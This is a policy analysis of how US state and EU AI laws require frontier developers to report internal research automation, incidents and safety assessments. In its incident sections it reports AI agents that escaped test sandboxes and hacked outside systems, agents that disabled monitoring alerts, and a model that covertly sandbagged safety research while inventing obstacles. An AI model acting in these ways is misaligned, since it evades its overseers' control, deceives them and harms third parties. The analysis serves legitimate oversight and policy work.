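Public-records law could make DIGIT cautious about sharing summaries with other agencies. The exemption meant for summaries refers to the wrong section of the act, but another clause exempts "any report" that DIGIT has sent to another government body. A shared copy might therefore have clearer protection than the original. But that clause applies only to New York's public-records law. California's exemption covers reports that companies file under California's own act, so a California agency would need other grounds to withhold a copy from New York.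 DIGIT would probably want a confidentiality agreement before sharing one.

Illinois is closer to California, since its sharing clause covers only incident reports.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their Model Reports on the understanding that it will treat them as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, the article requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, except in cases set out in the EU's trade-secrets directive. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

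These provisions restrict what officials may do with the information but have no equivalent of California's need-to-know test. According to a page on *Article 78*, the Commission can also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. That could in principle include American regulators, though it's unclear whether an agency of a single US state would qualify. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to share what it learned. In a statement published alongside the Commission's text, they urged the office to take part much more actively in international forums while respecting trade secrets.

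Article 78 also allows officials to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers (text as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal). According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act doesn't define this standard, and a company can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. These concerns matter less for Model Reports, which signatories have already agreed to provide almost entirely unredacted. They matter more if the AI Office asks follow-up questions, for example about how many agents a company runs, or deals with a non-signatory such as Meta.

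Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must also keep some documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them. These include a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and how the software components work together. For a research agent, this description could show what the model connects to, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask for it.

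### What the public gets without asking

The public doesn't have to request the following:

- **Frameworks:** Large developers must publish them in California now, in New York from 1 January 2027 and in Illinois from 2028.
- **Changes to frameworks:** In California and New York, a developer must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it.
- **Transparency reports:** These are due no later than the day a company releases a new or substantially modified model. A company can include the required information in its system card.
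- **Audit reports:** Illinois adds these, with redactions, once its audits start in 2028.
- **EU summaries:** Signatories publish short versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

In California and New York, companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

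The Model Report summaries that companies publish under the EU's rules can omit the information most relevant to research automation. A summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the account of how the company used the model to develop other models. That account may never leave the AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) also sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

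The public could learn about the automation of AI research from changes to a company's framework, if the framework makes specific commitments. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an employee will approve every large training run, then decides to let agents start some runs without that approval. It would have to change the framework to avoid breaking it, then publish the new version and a justification. A company that had promised only "appropriate oversight" could make the same decision without changing its framework.

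### The delay in a quarterly filing

Suppose that company makes its decision on 2 February 2026 and releases the model on 3 August. If it has to amend its framework and does so that day, the public learns of the change by 4 March, possibly before any official does. The company's first summary to California is due around 1 April, 58 days after the decision, if the default schedule is counted from 1 January. The Model Report is due to the EU's AI Office on 3 August, more than six months after the decision, or by 24 August if the office accepts a delay.

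Most changes won't affect a framework, so state officials have to wait for the next summary to learn about them. If a change is equally likely to happen on any day of the quarter, the average wait until the quarter ends is about 45 days, and the longest is 91. Drafting adds to the wait, because the company needs time to collect information and have lawyers review it. The states set a filing schedule but not how recent the contents must be, so a summary sent on 1 April could describe the company as it was at the end of February. With 30 days of drafting, the average wait is about 75 days and the longest about 121.

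Even these figures hold only if the company assesses the change before the quarter ends. If it doesn't, the change misses that summary and waits at least another three months.

Delay matters more when the measured quantity is growing quickly. If a quantity doubles every *T* days, a figure that is *L* days old understates the current value by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). A figure one doubling time old is half the current value, and a figure two doubling times old is a quarter.

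We can take a rough value of *T* from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which tested how well models choose AI experiments. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency with experimental computing had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The table applies that rate to three filing schedules, allowing 30 days for drafting. An official's latest figure ages until the next filing arrives, so the table shows its average and greatest age.

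| Schedule | Average age of latest figure | Understated by | Greatest age | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 75 days | 1.8 times | 121 days | 2.5 times |
| Every six months | 121 days | 2.5 times | 212 days | 5 times |
| Every year | 212 days | 5 times | 395 days | 20 times |

If a company moved from quarterly to yearly filing, officials would therefore wait four times as long for a new figure, and the possible error would grow by even more. Just before a new filing arrived, the old figure could be too low by a factor of 20 instead of 2.5. This makes New York's power to refuse a longer schedule more valuable than it might seem.

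TasteVal is only a stand-in for research automation. It measures one skill on eight tasks, not how much a company relies on its models. A company might be slow to use a new ability or might restrict it for safety. The trend is also less than a year old. Capabilities tend to jump when a developer finishes a new model, so a figure could stay accurate for two months and then be badly out of date the next day. Some measures also can't keep doubling. If AI leads a quarter of a company's research, two doublings would bring that share to 100%.

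Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February, gives a more direct example. On the default schedule, two filing dates fell between those months, around 1 April and 1 July. The first summary to cover August would have been due around 1 October, after Anthropic had published the estimate. On a six-month schedule, only one filing date would have fallen between those months, and Cal OES would not have received a summary covering August until January 2027.

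If the share had grown by a constant percentage each month, from 1% in mid-February to 26% in mid-August, it would have been about 2% at the end of March and 11% at the end of June. If drafting took a month, an official would have received the 11% figure at the end of July, when the true share was about 20%. This assumes Anthropic chose to include the figure.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

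A law can require a company to report at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed, or after a triggering event, such as a model getting new tools. California and New York mostly set fixed intervals for reports on internal use, while the EU combines event triggers with a six-month update for a company's most capable models on the market. Only serious events trigger incident reports, which are due within hours or days.

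An event trigger can bring news much sooner, but the company usually decides whether the event has happened. If officials hear nothing, either nothing important has changed or the company has judged that it hasn't. A fixed date removes some of this uncertainty, because officials know when to expect a filing and can ask about it if it doesn't arrive.

Gradual change can get past both. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to more tools throughout February. By March, the model may be substantially more capable, but the company may have treated every step as too small to report. The quarterly summary that follows contains none of the underlying test data.

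Suppose Northfield, the fictional developer, reassesses an internal model whenever a single update improves its score on a set of research tasks by 10% or more. Each weekly update improves the score by 4%, so none triggers a reassessment. After 13 weeks, the score is about 67% higher (1.04^13 ≈ 1.67). On the filing date, SB 53 only requires Northfield to summarize assessments it has made. Because no update triggered a new assessment, Northfield doesn't have to report the improvement.

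Kwon and Casper count the states' framework rules as a partial event trigger because a developer must describe when it considers a model modified enough to require disclosure. But that disclosure is a public transparency report, which is due only when the company releases the model. The rule therefore doesn't require a company to disclose even large changes to a model that only its staff use. SB 53's ambiguous "written updates" might cover these changes.

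As written, the EU's triggers handle gradual change better. An update depends on whether the company's case for the model's safety still holds, so the company should compare the model with the one it described in that case, not with last week's version. The exemption from the six-month update similarly depends on what has changed since the company's last report to the AI Office. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could still judge each change in isolation. That would be hard to reconcile with the wording, but the AI Office might not find out.

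The EU also allows more time than the six-month interval suggests. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, and the AI Office then waits for the new model's report. When a change triggers an update, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete it, then five business days to send it. If the company made the change deliberately and plans to put the changed model on the market, it must complete the update before doing so.

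One EU document, the Framework, can arrive much earlier. A signatory must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office access. Since the notification is due within two weeks of the model crossing the computing threshold, the AI Office should have the Framework within about seven weeks of that point, possibly while training continues. The AI Office would learn how the company plans to test the model, but not yet what the model does in the company's research.

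### Who gets what, and when

The table gives the timing that applies once each duty is in force. The EU timing applies if the company has signed the Code and the AI Act covers the model.

| Document | Recipient | Earliest date | Latest date | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California internal-use summary | Cal OES staff with a need to know | When the company finishes an assessment | About 91 days later plus drafting, or longer if the company chooses | Up to the company |
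| New York internal-use summary | DIGIT, and other government bodies if it shares | Same, from January 2027 | About 91 days later plus drafting, or longer if DIGIT agrees | Up to the company, unless DIGIT sets rules |
| Illinois internal-use summary | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Same, from January 2027 | About 91 days later plus drafting, or longer if the company chooses | Up to the company |
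| Framework change (California, New York) | Public | Day of the change | 30 days after a material change | Company's general approach, in more depth for New York |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Public | Before release | Day of release; never for unreleased models | Summary of risk assessments and their results |
| EU notification | Commission | Before the main training run | Two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or the company knows it will | Estimate of training compute |
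| EU Framework | AI Office | When the company finalizes it | Five business days later | Testing plans and risk forecasts, unredacted |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Launch, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Past and expected use, including in developing models |
| EU Model Report update | AI Office | When the company finishes it | Five business days later; at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | Revised report and list of changes |
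| EU published summary | Public | No set date | No deadline, and only if necessary | High-level results and safeguards |
| State annual reports | Governor and legislature | California: January 2027; New York: January 2028 | Yearly after that | Aggregated incidents; New York may add other safety information |

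## Do incidents inside AI companies reach the authorities?

A company must report a serious incident within days, so officials can learn of one long before the next quarterly summary. But California defines an incident narrowly, mostly as an event in which someone has died or been injured. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, and the state said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold.

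### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the California Legislature limited to four kinds of event:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
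4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

"Catastrophic risk" has the same meaning as in the internal-use summaries, so only very large-scale harm counts. Only the definition about deception can apply before anyone has been harmed, which makes it the most relevant for research agents.

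In SB 53's whistleblower chapter, theft of or tampering with weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property. The legislature left property damage out of the reporting duty, so a company would usually not have to report a theft that cost it a lot of money but injured nobody.

The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, including those whose revenues are too low for the internal-use duties. The reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The last field could help officials identify accidents that happened during research, but it takes only a yes or no, and the legislature didn't say whether testing an unreleased model counts as internal use.

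### The deadlines

New York's deadline will be much shorter than California's. The EU's Code of Practice sets four deadlines for an initial report, depending on the kind of harm.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
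| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be Cal OES. The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that meet one of the four definitions, so if a research agent nearly caused a fatal accident but staff stopped it in time, the company might not have to tell anyone.

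In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices problems immediately, and it never has to report incidents it doesn't notice. The EU's deadlines similarly run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories of the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

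### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked it for roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were running on experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation and had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

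OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is easy to explain for three of the four definitions.

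OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

The definition about weights also requires that someone die or be injured as a result. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in one case the state describes, agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Even if an agent had used access like this to copy a frontier model's weights, the definition wouldn't have applied without such harm.

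The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list for catastrophic risk. But the harm was access to five datasets, far below the law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

It is less clear whether the definition about deception applies, because it doesn't require an injury. The exception for evaluations, which OpenAI might have cited, covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and didn't intend them to get past its own real barriers.

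It is harder to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". They got around OpenAI's controls, but an agent can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The duty to report would also require evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents working together on an attack that their developer didn't notice seems like fairly good evidence of that, so the case against reporting depends mostly on whether there was any deception.

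Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047.

The EU's Code would have been more likely to require a report, because it lists cyberattacks separately from deaths and injuries. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had five days to report after learning that its models were involved, if the AI Act covered the experimental models. Because companies send these reports to the AI Office in confidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI sent one.

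### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment, so California's definition about deception would be hard to apply.

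Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, a firm Meta had hired. An Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline attributes this to another misconfiguration. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

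Some incidents affected public bodies. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also mentions a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote-count data, both involving Anthropic's models.

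None of these accounts mentions a death or injury, so SB 53 probably didn't require companies to report the incidents unless a model had deceived its developer. People learned of them mainly through company announcements and the press. Cal OES may have received voluntary reports or reports from the public, but it hasn't had to reveal any so far. Its first annual report could list very few incidents, even though companies disclosed dozens that year.

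### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and his office announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

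Other states also had to ask OpenAI for information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand by 15 states. OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, but Bonta had to proceed under the laws already in force.

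California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

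SB 53 isn't in the caption and isn't one of the two laws on which the suit is formally based. Bonta is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still play a part, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

This makes sense if the hack wasn't a reportable incident. The two laws in the caption also let Bonta ask a court to make OpenAI change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

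Bonta might have been able to use other parts of SB 53. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued in September that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's framework duty and its ban on misleading statements, though an internal policy isn't necessarily part of a company's published framework.

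During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not made roughly two-thirds of them public. The incident duty would not have required OpenAI to report any of them to Cal OES if none had caused an injury or involved the required kind of deception.

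Officials say they have had trouble getting details even with a subpoena. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organizations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court hasn't ruled yet.

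### When a research agent deceives its developer

The Hugging Face agents were taking a test. Misbehavior during ordinary research is more relevant to research automation, and OpenAI published two findings in the fall of 2026 that are closer to that case.

According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during normal work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. Hiding an alert from the people who rely on it also looks more like deception than breaking out of a test environment does. OpenAI would then have had to report the behavior if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which might depend on what the agent did while unmonitored. If an agent switched off a faulty alarm to finish a coding task, OpenAI could reasonably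 treat that as a bug.

The other finding is harder to classify. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

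One can reasonably argue that SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. A model that invents an obstacle is deceiving the people who gave it the task. If the task is to build or test a monitor, bad work could leave OpenAI with a weaker monitor, which it might then use on the next model. OpenAI's existing monitors also mostly missed the behavior, so Astra in effect got past them. The legislature directed courts to interpret the law "liberally" to serve its purposes, one of which is to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced systems. Covert sabotage of safety research looks like such a risk.

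The argument against reporting starts with the phrase "to subvert the controls or monitoring". Poor work on a research task doesn't disable any safeguard, and "to subvert" seems to require intent. OpenAI associated the drop in performance with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many tasks like these. A model that quietly avoids helping others evade monitors may be trying to protect monitoring, even though the research is meant to improve it.

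OpenAI could also argue that the exception for evaluations covers the results of the matched tasks, because it designed those tasks to bring out the difference in performance. What staff saw in ordinary work would still count, but a few anecdotes are weaker evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk than a controlled comparison. The comparison found a gap of six percentage points on coding tasks, which falls far short of showing a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths.

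On balance, OpenAI could defend a decision not to report, mainly because the law mentions the developer's controls and monitoring but not its safety research. The case for reporting would be much stronger if Astra had sabotaged a monitor that OpenAI was already using, or had written a flawed one that OpenAI then installed. OpenAI may have told Cal OES anyway, since SB 53 doesn't stop developers from reporting doubtful cases.

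The 15-day deadline is also hard to apply to conduct like this. The gap grew gradually during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. OpenAI could have "discovered" the incident when an employee first noticed an invented obstacle, when the matched tasks showed a pattern, or when its lawyers concluded that the pattern met the definition. These dates could be months apart.

The EU's incident deadlines probably wouldn't apply to Astra's conduct, because bad research doesn't by itself cause any of the harms in the table. The AI Office would be more likely to learn about the conduct from a Model Report, if the finding helped explain the model's systemic risks.

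### What incidents reveal about ordinary research

Even completely honest incident reports would leave out most research automation, because companies don't have to report agents that write code and run experiments without serious accidents. AI could take over nearly all of a company's research in a year when the company sent Cal OES no reports.

When a company does file a report, the report may show how it uses its agents. To describe how an agent got around its monitoring, the company might have to say what the agent was working on, what it had permission to do and who was supposed to check it. California requires only a "short and plain statement", so the company could leave most of this out. The EU's Code calls for more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

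Officials can't estimate the amount of automation from the number of reports, because the number also depends on how well agents behave and how carefully the company looks for problems. Suppose Northfield, the fictional developer, has 10 incidents in a quarter when its agents work a million hours, and 15 the next quarter, when they work three million. The number of incidents has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per million hours. An official who sees only the reports would think Northfield's agents were becoming more dangerous, and wouldn't know they were doing three times as much work.

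OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control has the same problem. We don't know how many tests OpenAI ran, so we can't say whether its agents escaped often or very rarely.

Officials can learn much more if an incident prompts them to investigate. In the complaint, Bonta cites the industry's attempts to have AI models build the next generation of models as one reason safeguards and oversight are essential. His office could use its subpoena power to ask how much of that work the models already do, if that was relevant to the investigation.

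## Can anyone check the filings, and what follows if they are false?

Nobody outside the company has to check an internal-use summary in California or New York, and the reporting laws give officials no right to see the evidence behind it. The laws depend mostly on companies' fear of penalties for false statements and on employees willing to report such statements. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers to investigate, but it may not be able to use them on a model that never leaves the company.

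### Summaries without the evidence

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require only "summaries", not the underlying test data, methods or raw incident logs. Officials therefore have to take a company's description of its own models at face value, as Kwon and Casper point out. They wrote in January 2026, before New York amended its act, but the final text also has no procedure for checking a summary. Cal OES has no express power to request anything beyond the summary of internal use, so the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others is generous on this point when it describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims.

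A power to demand information also helps only if officials know what to demand. Kwon and Casper's main example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could require a developer to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would first have to know that the bill covered the developer, which depends on facts held inside the company, such as how much computing power the training took. A company could use a powerful model in-house for years without the department finding out.

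The AI Office has a milder version of this problem. If a model never goes on the market, the Office may have only the company's general Framework to help it decide what to ask about.

Kwon and Casper's comparisons with nuclear power and drug trials suggest two ways to check the filings. On-site inspectors can compare a nuclear plant operator's reports with the instrument readings. The Food and Drug Administration knows from the trial protocol what a drug company planned to measure, so it can ask about any missing results.

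Cal OES gets no such plan. Suppose Northfield, the fictional developer, runs five tests of whether its research agents can evade monitoring and summarizes only the four that went well. That would probably break the law, which covers "any assessment", but Cal OES would have no list of tests to compare with the summary. A public framework could serve as a protocol if the company used it to commit to particular tests at particular times. The EU's Code comes closer, since it requires a company to tell the AI Office in advance which events will lead to a test.

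The comparison with reactors is limited because inspectors can measure a reactor's temperature, pressure and radiation against agreed limits, but there is no agreed measure of how likely an agent is to escape its developer's control. Kwon and Casper also accept that closer oversight would require secure facilities and expert staff, and that companies have real trade secrets to protect. They argue that regulators of other high-stakes industries have found ways to verify claims without revealing such secrets.

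Officials can do some checking without inspecting the company, by comparing its filings with what it publishes. If Northfield told Cal OES in April that its agents worked only under close supervision, then released the model in August with a system card describing unsupervised overnight runs in March, an official who read both would have good reason to ask about the discrepancy. But officials can't make this comparison until the company publishes something, which it may never do for a model that only employees use.

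### The ban on false statements

California law prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule is limited to public statements, so both should apply to a confidential summary.

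An exception covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company has to meet both conditions, so a sincere but unreasonable belief is no defense.

The rule is easiest to enforce against statements of plain fact. If Northfield wrote that a human expert reviewed every change to its training code, and its records showed that experts had reviewed 38%, the Attorney General would have a simple case. A statement that the risk was "low" is much harder to challenge. METR found one of Anthropic's "very low" ratings inadequately supported, but that doesn't show the rating was false, let alone unreasonable.

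This gives companies another reason to be vague. SB 53 doesn't require details but penalizes false ones, so a cautious lawyer would take the details out. The word "misleading" limits this somewhat. If Northfield wrote that it monitored its agents, knowing that they had repeatedly switched the monitors off, a court might well find the sentence misleading even though it was literally true.

A false figure for research automation might not break SB 53, because the law's ban on false statements covers only those about catastrophic risk or its management. Suppose Northfield told the state that AI led 10% of its research when the real share was 40%. The ban would apply if Northfield used the figure to argue that its agents had few opportunities to cause harm. If the figure appeared only as background, the state would probably have to rely on another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

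### Who can investigate, and what a violation costs

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a false statement, fails to send a required summary, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but they don't appear in the penalty section.

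A million dollars is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. Four false quarterly summaries could cost a company up to $4 million if each counts as one violation, or more if a court counts every false statement separately.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but the summaries go to Cal OES, which has no express power to pass them on. Lawyers investigating a false summary would presumably have the "specific need to know" that the law requires, but an investigation would start only if someone already suspected the summary was false.

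The California Attorney General can also seek information directly from the company under general powers that don't come from SB 53, as the office did when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the act. The state's attorney general will bring the cases. DIGIT must consider sending summaries to the attorney general, so the people who can sue are more likely to read them than in California.

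The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

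| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Demanding information | Attorney General's general subpoena power | Attorney General's general subpoena power | Formal requests under the AI Act |
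| Testing a model | No express power | No express power | Yes, including through outside experts |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving an "incomplete" answer to a formal request. In California, an incomplete summary is a problem only if the omission makes it misleading or if the summary leaves out an assessment the company had to include.

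The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fine or compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model in the four months since it gained these powers. In California, there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

### Employees who speak up

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Journalists can't observe internal AI use, so enforcement there depends mostly on whistleblowers.

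SB 53's special protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence them, for going to any of these:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

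The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's reporting and safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A false summary would count as a violation. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to Cal OES, even though that agency receives the summaries, so an employee who warned it about a false one would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

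Covered employees get fairly strong protection. In court, they need to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

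Lawmakers narrowed the group of protected workers late in the process. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors" of large developers. By September, the committee's description mentioned only employees, and the signed law covers only those with the safety responsibilities described above. However, the law applies the protections at frontier developers of every size. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments also weakened safeguards critics had sought.

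"Illusion" seems too strong. SB 53 preserves other employees' rights under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer who learned that a summary was false could rely on that protection. One argument for the narrower group is that safety staff are the people best able to recognize a catastrophic risk.

The main gap affects engineers who see something dangerous but legal. Letting a research agent rewrite its own monitoring code might be reckless, but it violates SB 53 only if the company had promised not to. A safety employee could report it as a danger, while the engineer who set it up would have to find a law it violated. The engineers and contractors who work with agents every day are also the most likely to notice how much research the agents have taken over.

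Even a protected employee may not realize that a summary is false, because the lawyer who writes it may not know what the agents do, and the engineer who does know will probably never read it. Kwon and Casper add that a whistleblower has to understand why a problem matters to regulators and accept the risk to their career.

New York's act has no whistleblower chapter, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law partly makes up for this. It protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report to a supervisor or public body what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer in New York who reported a legal but dangerous use of agents might therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco.

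Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors and trainees as well as employees, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. But much frontier research takes place in the United States, where an employee would struggle to enforce an EU directive against an American employer.

### The accusations against OpenAI

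The Midas Project's September complaint about OpenAI is the most detailed public allegation that a company has violated SB 53. The group alleges at least three violations in 2026. Forlini reports that its argument rests on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. OpenAI said there that it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

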